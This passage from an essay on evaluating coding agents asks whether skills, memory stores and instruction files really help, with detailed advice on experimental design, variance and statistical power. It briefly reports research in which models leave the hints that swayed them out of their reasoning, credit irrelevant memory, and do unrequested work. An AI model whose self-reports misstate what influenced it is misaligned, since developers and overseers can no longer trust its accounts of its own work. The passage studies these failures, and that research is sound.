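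In the 49 pairs of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rules assigned 522 labels to the 696 divergences. About 186 labels were for extra handling of unusual cases, 184 for copying text from the skill where it didn't fit, and 99 for work that nobody had requested. The rest were mainly for redundant exploration. The paper concludes that skills "substantially reshape agent behavior", although the average pass rate (here the share of a task's unit tests that passed) barely changed.

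That would follow if two runs without the skill were nearly identical. The paper does not report such a comparison. The experimenters dropped a plan to run 17 tasks three times per condition so that they could run all 49 once per condition. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate the variation within a task and call the contrast descriptive rather than causal.

Other experiments suggest that the variation is large, even at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks its most likely next token. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested whether a simulated user's feedback helps a web development agent after its first attempt fails. The feedback could not affect the first attempts, so these should have matched with and without it. They differed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). In *ReFold* (2026), seven agent configurations each ran twice on the same 50 tasks, and in six of them between 2 and 7 tasks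 flipped in each direction. (This also weakens Khan and Bhuyan's control slightly, since they derived its zero without running the prompts again. With answers of a sentence or two, the error is probably small.)

These figures count only changed outcomes. Differences in behaviour should be even more common, because two runs can reach the same outcome by different routes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that runs of the same agent diverge early and that the differences carry through to later steps. This could also explain why 84% of divergences in the skill audit fell in the exploration and writing stages. The audit presents this pattern as evidence that skills change what the agent attends to, but runs without any skill might show it too.

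One of its examples looks a lot like ordinary variation between runs. On a Clojure programming task, the two runs searched the code differently, wrote essentially equivalent changes and got the same test results. The audit counted 28 divergences and attributed the different searches to the skill's advice on tools. But the quoted advice is to prefer a particular set of Clojure tools, and in the published excerpts neither run uses them. Both use the same general search commands in a different order.

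The rules also treat the two runs differently. One check finds files that only the run with the skill wrote, and it accounts for 112 of the 696 divergences, but no matching check finds files that only the other run wrote. Extra error handling is labelled when it appears in the run with the skill and the skill mentions the case. If an agent adds such handling in some runs but not others, this rule will sometimes attribute a coincidence to the skill.

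The token counts support the same conclusion. On one task, the run with the skill used 22 times as many tokens as the run without it. On another, it used about a hundredth as many, with no change in the tests passed. A short instruction document seems unlikely to have caused both differences. Variation between runs or faulty token counts seem more likely explanations, at least for the most extreme differences.

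The missing control would be simple to add. The experimenters could run the agent a second time without the skill, randomly choose one of the two runs without it to stand in for the run with the skill, and apply the same audit to that pair:

excess divergence = divergence with and without the skill − divergence between two runs without it

If the skill had no effect on behaviour, the two terms would be equal on average. This comparison uses the same idea as Khan and Bhuyan's control and would need only 49 more runs.

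Some of the skill's influence would very likely still show up under this control, because copied text is harder to explain by chance than a different order of searches. In a task on writing safe shell scripts, the agent reproduced the skill's opening lines and followed its template closely. The audit labels this kind of copying destructive, but the share of tests passed on that task rose from 73% to 91%. There are no human-labelled examples to check the audit's labels against, and with one run per condition, the rise could be partly luck.

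### What citations and traces are good for

Traces can show where a component stops working, which a pass rate can't. In Xu and colleagues' data, one memory system inserted a block of general working principles into almost every run. The block made up 26% of the text the system delivered, but the agent visibly acted on it in only 9 of the 1,996 runs that received it. In another system, 68% of the delivered text repeated entries that the agent could still see. A team that found either pattern in its own logs could try cutting that text first.

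Traces are also a good source of hypotheses, especially when the same thing happens in several independent runs. A stored memory about a past change to Django, a web framework, misled the agent on the same task in all four runs. Xu and colleagues traced the error to a proposal to remove an optimisation that the accepted fix had kept. This suggests that the agent will do better on that task without the memory, which a team can test with a few more runs.

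The trace alone isn't enough to test such a prediction. Suppose the billing company's agent reads the note about the missing database, starts the database, and then passes the refund tests. The log shows that the note arrived, the agent followed it and the run succeeded, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the note. The agent might have seen the connection error in the first failed test and started the database one step later, in which case the note saved a little time but did not change the result. Or it might have misread the error and rewritten working code, in which case the run succeeded because of the note.

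Material can also change what an agent does without leaving any sign of use in the log. In Yang and Fan's tests, irrelevant skills changed agents' behaviour without giving them anything to follow.

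## Can agents or developers tell what helped them?

After each bug, the billing company's scaffold could ask the agent to rate how useful the memory was, and every month the engineers could estimate how much time it had saved them. Both answers are easy to collect. The agent may know which notes it followed, and the engineers may know how long the job took, but neither saw the same job done without the memory, so both have to guess whether it helped.

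That guess is likely to depend on how the run went. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that one success or failure doesn't show which of the many actions in a run caused it. Anything present during a successful run can therefore get some of the credit. The explanation also comes after the result, when it is easy to write one that fits.

### A useless memory with good ratings

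Suppose the agent fixes 60% of bugs whether or not it has memory, so the uplift is zero. After each run it sees the test results and says whether the memory was useful. It says yes after 80% of successes and 30% of failures. In 100 runs with memory, the results are:

| Agent's rating | Passed | Failed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Not useful | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| All runs | 60 | 40 | 60% |

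The pass rate is 50 points higher when the agent calls the memory useful, although the memory did nothing. The whole gap comes from the agent's habit of giving more credit after a success. If p is the pass rate, and the agent says yes after a share s of successes and a share f of failures, then

pass rate when rated useful = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

This is above p whenever s is larger than f. (The 80% and 30% in the last column match the agent's two habits only by coincidence.)

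Asking for the rating before the agent sees the test results would help, but an agent can often tell how a run is going. Even if the agent judged every note's relevance perfectly, confounding could produce a similar table, because familiar bugs tend to match more stored notes and to be easier.

Suppose a developer sees this table and tries to get more runs into the top row by tuning the search to attach memory only to familiar bugs. If the agent passes 90% of those bugs with or without memory, it will call the memory useful in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75% of the runs that have it, up from 60%. The pass rate over all bugs will still be 60%.

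Another way is to favour notes that echo the wording of the bug report. Suppose the agent then calls the memory useful after 95% of successes and 60% of failures. The share of runs with a good rating rises from 60% to 81%. If the table had shown the effect of useful memories, the pass rate should have risen to about 70%, but it stays at 60%. If the new notes distracted the agent and cut its pass rate to 57%, it would still call the memory useful in 80% of runs, and the developer would keep a change that made the agent worse.

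Ratings that follow a run's outcome will also misjudge notes that gave useful guidance in a failed run or caused harmful detours in a successful one. Xu and colleagues' data include both kinds of note.

A separate judge can also have trouble telling what affected the outcome. Lee and colleagues collected 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. A judging model compared each failure with a run without memory and attributed 52% of the failures to a memory item that the agent had followed. But when Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before. With one of the memory stores, it failed 6.5% of them, yet the judge attributed 38 of the 62 failures it examined from that store to a memory item. The memory may have caused some failures while preventing others, or the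 agent may have failed some of these tasks anyway. Lee and colleagues note that the judge's labels reflect the agent's stated reasoning, which may not be what produced the outcome.

### Asking a model what influenced it

Researchers can check a model's account of what influenced its answers to short questions, because it is easy to ask each question with and without some added text. In 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer suggested by the user, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends this test.

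Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a developer who reads only an agent's closing summary could miss most of the admissions. The exact figures are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, and because each condition was run only once, so some of the changed answers may be ordinary variation.

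Models may also report harm more readily than help. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, while solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. An agent that treated its notes this way would tell its developer about most of the harmful notes but almost none of the helpful ones.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this whole line of research, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might leave out where an idea came from and still give the steps it used. That is a fair objection to calling the reasoning unfaithful, but it doesn't help a team that wants to know whether the added text changed the answer.

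Models can also credit a hint too often. A model that credited everything in its context would never miss an influence, but its reports wouldn't show which information mattered. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, therefore count both missed and false credit. They gave eleven frontier models factual questions along with an answer suggested by the user, and told the models to end with a line naming any supplied information they had relied on. They then compared each answer with four more that the model gave without the suggestion. A suggestion counts as influential if the model followed it and gave the same answer in at most one of the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model didn't follow it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of those runs. They left out the cases in between.

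Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced them. Of the other two, GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the non-influential ones, so its reports were almost uninformative. GPT-5.5's reports were more informative, as it credited 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the non-influential ones.

Even a model with GPT-5.5's rates would often credit the wrong items in a memory store where few items matter. *MemCredit* (2026) tested single memory items in web agents by removing them, and for about 87% of the items measured no effect on the agent's decision. If a model with GPT-5.5's rates reported on 1,000 such items, it would credit 72 of the 131 that had an effect and 200 of the 869 that had none, so nearly three-quarters of its credit would go to items that made no difference. This is only a rough illustration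 because the two experiments are so different, but any rater that sometimes gives false credit will have this problem when most items do nothing.

Training can make the reports much more accurate. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on their own answers, changing only the closing line so that it named the added text when removing that text would have changed the answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of influential text that a model names and the share of non-influential text that it doesn't name. Guessing scores 0.50. Training raised the models' scores from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Instructing models to name only text that changed the answer produced much lower scores than training did.

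However, the training labels come from runs without the added text, so a team would need many with-and-without comparisons before it could trust the reports. It would need these comparisons for each kind of text it cared about, since training on user suggestions alone made the reports about other kinds worse. The labels also record only whether the text changed the answer, not whether the answer improved.

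A developer could instead ask the model what it would have done without the text. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tried this with models that read both images and text, asking each what it would answer without one of the inputs and then withholding that input. Two of the models were also tested with four alternative wordings of the request. The answers changed more than the models had predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons, and less in only 4. The predictions also depended heavily on the wording. The original prompt told the models to expect the same answer if the missing input added nothing, and removing that remark raised the median predicted change on one dataset from 10.3% to 32.0%. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) similarly looks for single words whose removal changes what the model writes, although the model judges that it would not.

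### Lessons written from bad luck

Many memory systems have the agent write a lesson after each run and read it before later ones. A mistaken explanation of one run can then become part of the agent's context in later runs. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's good decision fails by chance.

The experiment used 256 invented scenarios in which an agent had a routine job, such as sending invoices, and a choice of two tools. A log covered 180 to 365 past runs of each tool. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run that used one of the tools and ended in either a success or a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system. A new session of the same model then read the log, the result of the previous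 run and one memory item, and chose a tool for the next run.

After the better tool failed by chance, models that read a lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% both for models that read an irrelevant item instead and for models that read a lesson from a success of the better tool. One failure should hardly matter, because it lowers the success rate of a tool with 204 successes in 240 runs only from 85.0% to 84.6%.

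Nakayashiki's main estimate allows for the possibility that news of a failure changes the choice by itself. It takes the rate of choosing the worse tool after a failure minus the rate after a success, and compares this difference between models with a lesson from the previous run and models with an irrelevant item:

(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

All the models had the same log, so the lesson gave them no new evidence about the tools. Its effect seems to have depended on the news of the failure, because models given the same lesson after a successful run chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the lesson's advice from the effect of mentioning the failure twice.

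Not all of the 11.2 points reflect clear mistakes, because a model could reasonably suspect that the tool had just broken unless it was told that failures were independent, one-off events. In half of the scenarios the log included a statement to that effect, and there the effect of the lesson was 4.2 points. In the other half it was 18.1 points. After the chance failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time with the lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The verdict in one of Opus's lessons began "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". After a lucky success of the worse tool, the corresponding effect was only 0.2 points.

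Changing the instructions for writing lessons reduced the problem. Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and the rate of choosing the worse tool after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when the writer got the same instruction for successes and failures and could say that nothing needed to change. The test was synthetic, with one lesson at a time, and doesn't show how often real agents get into such situations. But a model's own bad explanation can still mislead it when the full record is in context.

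### Developers' sense of their own speed

The best evidence on developers comes from experiments on AI tools as a whole, so it bears on memories and instruction files only by analogy. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real issues they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. They completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now long out of date.

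| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the work | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Machine learning experts | −38% |
| Economists | −39% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but a 20% saving is well outside that range. The issues took two hours on average, so each developer had worked about 30 hours across the two conditions, but their belief barely changed.

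One possible reason is that the developers mistook ease for speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings showed that, when using AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. The trial can't confirm this explanation. But no developer did the same issue both with and without AI, so they had no direct comparison to learn from.

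The developers could tell long jobs from short ones. The correlation between their forecast and actual times was 0.64 for issues with AI and 0.59 for issues without it. But they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. An engineer at the billing company might likewise know which bugs were hard and still be wrong about whether memory helped with them.

Judging whether a context component helped is probably harder than judging whether an AI tool did, because developers at least know when they are using the tool. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents. Eleven rarely read their growing instruction files in full and could not confirm which rules the agent had followed. Ten inspected the agent's code only when the results were wrong. Developers who work this way will notice a rule that causes problems sooner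 than a rule that has no effect.

The 2025 trial doesn't show that AI slows developers down today. METR began a second experiment that August, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%) (METR, 2026). Becker, Rush and colleagues call these data an unreliable signal in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), mainly because more developers were refusing to join a study that would make them work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some people off.

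Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that take ten hours each without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the experiment will find a saving of only about 7%. The coin flip still allows a fair comparison for the 70 submitted tasks, but it can't correct for the 30 missing ones. Positivity fails for those tasks because they have no chance of being done without AI.

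METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. Other problems make the size of the error hard to judge. One developer finished none of the tasks for which the coin flip had ruled out AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. A company testing a memory store would have the same selection problem if its engineers could keep the bugs that depended most on memory out of the experiment.

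METR has since tried a design that leaves less room for such choices. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all spent eight hours speeding up the same script for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They couldn't choose the task, and none of them had to work without AI. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour performance, a 1.8-fold speed-up. However, the result covers only one task and doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

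Meanwhile, self-reported gains have grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. People can use AI to do many quick jobs that weren't worth doing before, which raises speed more than value. Today's tools may well produce gains of this size, but there is some evidence of exaggeration. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

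### What self-reports are good for

People are better at reporting what happened than at judging what would have happened otherwise. Becker and colleagues' 2025 trial relied on developers' own records of how long each issue took, but compared issues using the coin flip that decided whether AI was allowed. The developers made their forecasts before the flip, so the trial could use them to adjust for difficulty. The issues with AI allowed were slightly harder by chance, and the adjustment reduced the gap in completion time from 34% to 19%. The billing company could likewise have its agent rate the difficulty of each bug, as long as the agent does so before the scaffold decides whether to include memory.

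Some outcomes can only be measured by asking people. If the company wants to know whether memory makes the agent's work less tiring to review, it has to ask the engineers. It should ask how tiring each review was, preferably without telling them which runs had memory, and compare the answers itself. If it asked whether memory made a review easier, the engineers would have to guess what reviewing a run without memory would have been like. Surveys can also cover many more people and questions than an experiment, which is METR's main reason for continuing to run them.

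An agent's comments on its notes can also help a developer correct them. If the agent reports that a note gives an old port number for the refund database, the developer can check the port and fix the note without knowing whether it affected the run. In Zhang and colleagues' system, MemoSync, the agent reports which memory items it uses, and the developer can edit them or limit where they apply. In a study with 132 participants, those who used MemoSync performed better than those with automatic memory or plain memory files. The system changed many things at once, so this result doesn't show that the agent's reports were accurate.

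A team that still wants usefulness ratings can test them with little extra work. In a random sample of runs, the team could replace the retrieved notes with irrelevant ones of the same length and ask the agent for the usual rating. If the irrelevant notes score about as well as the real ones, the team can stop collecting ratings. If the real notes score higher, the agent can at least recognise a relevant note, but the team still has to run the agent without memory to find out whether the notes raise the pass rate.

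## How is a with-and-without experiment designed?

Suppose the billing company takes 100 old bugs and runs its agent on each of them three times with the memory store and three times without it. For these 600 runs to give a fair estimate of the uplift, the two conditions, or arms, must differ only in the memory store. Even then, the estimate will have some error, but the company can work out its likely size before paying for the runs.

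### Setting up the two arms

Every run on a task should start from the same state. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering and started both arms from copies of the same container, with the repository at a fixed commit and the same installed packages and time limits. The billing company would restore its code to the version just before each fix.

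The experiment must also keep the agent from finding existing solutions to the test tasks. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, deleted later commits from each project's history and blocked access to GitHub, where the agents could have found the accepted solution. Notes can also reveal answers, so the memory store must exclude notes written while fixing the bugs in the test. Kang, Mikolajczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces*, split their tasks into five groups and wrote the skills for each group from runs on the other four.

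The model is harder to hold fixed, because a provider can change a hosted model without notice. In most of their comparisons, Kang and colleagues reused earlier runs as the arm without skills. When they repeated such runs in a pilot on 24 tasks, the pass rate was 25.8%, compared with 33.8% in the earlier runs. Chance could explain part of that gap on so few tasks, but 8 points is more than the gain they measured from skills in any domain. The company should run both arms in the same period and in random order.

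Only one component should differ between conditions. Khatri's third condition replaced the project's instruction file with wiki pages that the agent could look up on demand. This changed both how the agent received the content and the content itself, since the wiki was 10 and 18 times as long as the file for two of the three projects. Changing several settings as a package, as *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) does, measures the effect of the package but not of any single rule in it.

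In the arm without the component, the agent must have no other way to get it. Khatri removed the instruction file from the project folder in every condition, and Han and colleagues deleted any skills that came with the repository. In the other arm, the agent must actually receive the component. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) describes an experiment on whether feedback helps an agent tune software. The experimenters decided in advance to stop both arms if the first result kept in the feedback arm had no feedback attached. This rule ended one attempt at iteration 7 of 20, by which point the two arms had produced identical results. Without the rule, the experimenters would have reported that feedback has no effect.

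### Comparing the agent with itself, and with filler

Before testing the memory, the company can run both arms without it and analyse the results in the usual way. Any difference is then noise, and it should be about as large as the analysis predicts. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports this check for seven agents. When all the cases in a run shared one random seed, the variance was 1.7 times the predicted value, so an analysis that treated the cases as independent would have understated the uncertainty. When each case had its own seed, the variance was 0.9 times the predicted value. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) uses a simpler check that repeats only the baseline, three times, to measure how much results vary when nothing changes.

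A third arm can contain irrelevant text of equal length, as in Yang and Fan's tests, to separate the effect of a component's content from that of a longer prompt. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Huang (2026) wrote a guide to setting up office supplies with the same layout as each data-science skill and within 1% of its length in tokens. The pass rate was 68.3% with no skill, 66.9% with the office guide and 67.5% with the real skill. None of these differences was distinguishable from chance. Huang calls the office guide a control, "not a harmless placebo", because unrelated instructions can change what a model does. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) reports a test in which invented facts replaced part of a summary of the agent's situation, and the agent made 18% more retrieval calls than it did with no summary. Compared only with that control,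 a summary that had no effect would appear to reduce retrieval calls. An experiment that adds a filler arm should therefore also keep the arm without the component.

Memory can also be compared with an excerpt of the same length from the same source. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* compares summaries of past sessions with the end of the original record, cut to the same number of tokens. The excerpt still contained the necessary information in 29% of cases. It raised the score by 0.31 in those cases and changed it by −0.01 in the rest, so the extra text helped only when it contained that information.

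### Which runs count?

The comparison should include every run in which the agent had the skill, even if the agent never opened it. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, shows that keeping only the runs in which the agent opened the skill can badly distort the result. Suppose an agent passes half its runs whatever it reads, and opens a skill in exactly the runs that are going to pass. The runs in which it opened the skill have a pass rate of 100%, while separate runs without the skill have a pass rate of 50%, so a useless skill seems to add 50 percentage points. Pairing each run with one on the same task doesn't help, because the selection happens among runs of the same task. If the agent opened the skill only when it got into trouble, the skill would look worse than it is.

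The safe comparison includes every run in which the agent could have used the component. Kang and colleagues included runs in which the agent never read the skill, and *Skill Following* (2026) reports the effect over all tasks as well as the effect on tasks where the agent retrieved a skill. Runs in which the agent ignores the skill dilute its measured effect, and detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes about 16 times as many tasks. To test whether the text itself helps, a team can put it in the context of every run in one arm, as Han and colleagues did with a command at the start of the prompt. This doesn't measure how much the skill would help if the agent had to choose to open it.

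The company should also decide how to handle crashes and timeouts before anyone sees the outcomes. If memory slows the agent and the company discards runs that time out, the results will leave out some of the harm. Han and colleagues scored timeouts as zero and reran only the runs that failed because of infrastructure problems, such as a lost connection to the model.

### The estimate and its error

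For each task i, the analyst averages the k runs in each arm and takes the difference:

dᵢ = average result with the component − average result without it

The estimated uplift is the average of dᵢ over the n tasks. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true uplift, is

standard error = sqrt((v + w/k) / n)

Here v is the variance of the true effect from task to task, and w is the run-to-run variance within a task, averaged over tasks and summed over the two arms. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a single model's score in this way, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) does the same for the difference between two models on the same questions.

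An agent that passes a task with probability p has a run-to-run variance of p(1 − p) on it. This is at most 0.25, so w is at most 0.5. Suppose the company's bugs are all close to that maximum and the true effect of memory has a standard deviation of 10 points across bugs, so that v = 0.01. With 100 bugs and three runs per arm, the standard error is

sqrt((0.01 + 0.5/3) / 100) = 0.042, or 4.2 points

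Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. At the usual 5% significance level, an experiment has 80% power if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors, which here is nearly 12 points. An estimate must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the additional 0.84 means that 80% of estimates will. If memory added 10 points, the company would fail to detect the effect about one time in three.

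Using the same bugs in both arms reduces the standard error, because the difference between arms on a given bug doesn't depend on how hard that bug is. In the earlier example, half the bugs are easy and half are hard, with an uplift of 10 points on both. With three runs per bug in each arm, the standard error is 3.2 points if both arms use the same 100 bugs, compared with 5.3 points if each arm uses a different 100.

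The company can calculate a finished experiment's standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the dᵢ by the square root of n, without knowing v or w. It needs v and w to plan the next experiment, and can estimate them from a pilot with at least two runs per arm. The spread of repeated runs gives an estimate of w, and subtracting w/k from the variance of the dᵢ gives an estimate of v.

Whether v belongs in the formula depends on what the company wants to know. If it cared only about these 100 bugs, the run-to-run term would be enough. But it cares about future bugs, so the choice of these 100 is another source of error. Leaving v out can make small effects look easy to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports ten runs of each agent on the same 500 coding tasks, with a gap of 2.2 to 6.0 points in the share solved between an agent's best and worst run. According to *Identical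 Runs, Different Results* (2026), that paper's power analysis requires about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. When v is zero, the formula likewise requires four times as many runs to detect half the effect. If v were 0.01, the standard error on 500 tasks could never fall below 0.45 points, so no number of repeats would give 80% power to detect a 1-point gain on new tasks.

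Lowering the model's temperature is a poor way to reduce run-to-run variation, w. Miller points out that it can turn this variation into variation between tasks, which repeated runs can't average away. It can also change the agent under test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

### Could the difference be chance?

If memory made no difference, the labels "with" and "without" would be interchangeable on each bug, so each dᵢ would be just as likely to have the opposite sign. A sign-flip test tries every combination of signs and recalculates the average each time. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Han and colleagues ran this test on ten differences per skill, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With 100 bugs there are too many combinations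 to try, so a computer samples several thousand at random.

A permutation test uses the same idea with more than two conditions. Khatri shuffled the three condition labels within each task and checked how often the shuffled pass rates varied as much as the real ones. Both tests assume that the labels are interchangeable if the component has no effect. Kang and colleagues warn that their data may not meet this assumption, because the runs without skills were done earlier and were not randomised together with the runs with skills.

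The tests should treat each task, rather than each run, as one unit, because repeated runs on the same bug are not independent evidence about future bugs. If v is 0.09, an analyst who treats 100 bugs with 30 repeats each as 3,000 independent pairs will calculate a standard error of 1.4 points when the true figure is 3.3. Tasks can also be related to each other, such as bugs in the same module. Miller found that the standard error on one reading benchmark tripled after accounting for several questions being about the same passage. When tasks are related in this way, the analyst should flip or resample whole groups.

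A team that tests many components will find some that appear to work only because of chance. Han and colleagues flagged 6 of their 98 skills at p < 0.05, 4 as helpful and 2 as harmful, and describe no correction for the number of tests. If no skill had any effect, they would still expect to flag up to about 5. Some of the six effects are probably real, since the largest gain was 17.7 points and appeared with every agent and model they tried.

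The usual correction, Holm's method, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Kang and colleagues applied it to six sets of skills for a bank's IT support desk. The best set gained 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.4, but its corrected p-value was 0.11. In Han and colleagues' experiment, no skill could have passed Holm's correction, however much it helped. The smallest p-value that ten differences can produce is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, and multiplying that by the 98 tests gives 0.19. With twelve tasks per skill instead of ten, a skill that helped on every task would have passed. Treating the first round as a screen and testing the six flagged skills again on new tasks would take fewer runs.

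### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that a component has no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. To claim that an effect is small, a team needs an equivalence test. The team first chooses a margin, say 3 points, below which it wouldn't care about the effect. It then checks that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3, which rules out a larger effect in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) follows a method that fixes these margins in advance, so that nobody can pick one to suit the result.

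Showing that a component has little or no effect takes a large sample. In the company's experiment, the 90% interval extends 6.9 points on either side of the estimate, so even a measured uplift of zero would only rule out effects larger than about 7 points. If the true effect were zero, an experiment would need about 1,700 bugs, each run three times per arm, to have an 80% chance of ruling out effects larger than 3 points.

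Khatri reports that the effect of instruction files on correctness is below 10 points for Claude Code, based on 15 tasks, and below 15 points for Codex, based on 17. In Khatri's simulation, however, an experiment with 17 tasks detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Most of the real tasks gave the same result in every run, which makes the interval around the estimated effect narrow. The bounds may hold for similar tasks, but an instruction file had little chance to change the result on most of them. Khatri therefore calls the bounds descriptive and does not claim a properly powered equivalence result.

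### Tasks that always pass or always fail

Memory can't help with a bug the agent already fixes every time, and it probably won't help with one far beyond the agent's ability. Suppose the agent always fixes 50 of the 100 bugs, never fixes 20, and fixes the other 30 in about half its runs. Memory raises the pass rate on those 30 by 10 percentage points and changes nothing elsewhere, so the average uplift is 3 points. The standard error also falls, because the other 70 bugs add no noise, but only to 2.2 points. The uplift is therefore 1.4 standard errors, the same as if the company had run only the 30 bugs and skipped the other 420 runs.

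This is common. In Huang's experiment, only 17 of the 56 tasks had a pass rate between 30% and 80% without a skill. It also limits what a sign-flip test can detect, because a task with no difference between the arms stays at zero whichever sign it gets. If only five tasks differ, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so the test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level.

A company can look for borderline bugs before the experiment, but it should not reuse those runs as the baseline. If it picks bugs because the agent failed them without memory and then counts those same failures in the baseline, the pass rate will seem to rise with memory even if memory does nothing. It also has to screen with the agent it will test, because a bug that is borderline for one agent may not be for another. Of the 15 tasks that Khatri gave to both agents, 6 were borderline for exactly one of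 them. The experiment will then measure the uplift on borderline bugs, which is larger than the uplift over all bugs if memory does nothing for the rest. The company should still include some bugs that the agent always passes, because they can show whether memory does harm.

A finer-grained outcome measure can also help. Han and colleagues scored each run by the share of checks it passed, which can change even when the agent never passes all of them.

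A team can check whether a set of tasks could reveal any benefit by including a component that should certainly help, such as a note containing a fact the agent needs but lacks. Huang's experiment had no such comparison, and Huang acknowledges that its tasks might not reveal the benefit of a well-written skill.

### More tasks or more repeats?

In the power simulation, with 17 tasks and a true effect of 15 points, increasing the repeats from 3 to 10 raised the power from 13% to 58%. These numbers don't support Khatri's conclusion that adding repeats "barely helps" and that future experiments need more tasks.

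The increase is larger than the standard-error formula can explain. Power of 13% corresponds to an effect of about 0.83 standard errors, and power of 58% to about 2.16, so the standard error must have shrunk by a factor of 2.6. Going from 3 repeats to 10 can shrink it by a factor of at most sqrt(10/3) = 1.83, and only if v is zero. That would raise the power to about 33%. If variation between tasks dominated, as Khatri says, the power would have stayed near 13%.

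The significance test may explain some of the discrepancy. With 3 repeats, many tasks are tied between the arms, which makes significance hard to reach. With 10 repeats there are fewer ties, which is an advantage the formula doesn't account for. Khatri may also have been thinking of the large differences in difficulty between tasks. Pairing removes that variation, and only differences between tasks in the effect itself limit how much repeats can help.

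The formula shows when each kind of extra run is worthwhile. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for w = 0.5. For example, v would be 0.09 if memory added 30 points on half the bugs and subtracted 30 on the other half.

| Design | Total runs | v = 0.01 | v = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 3 runs per arm | 600 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
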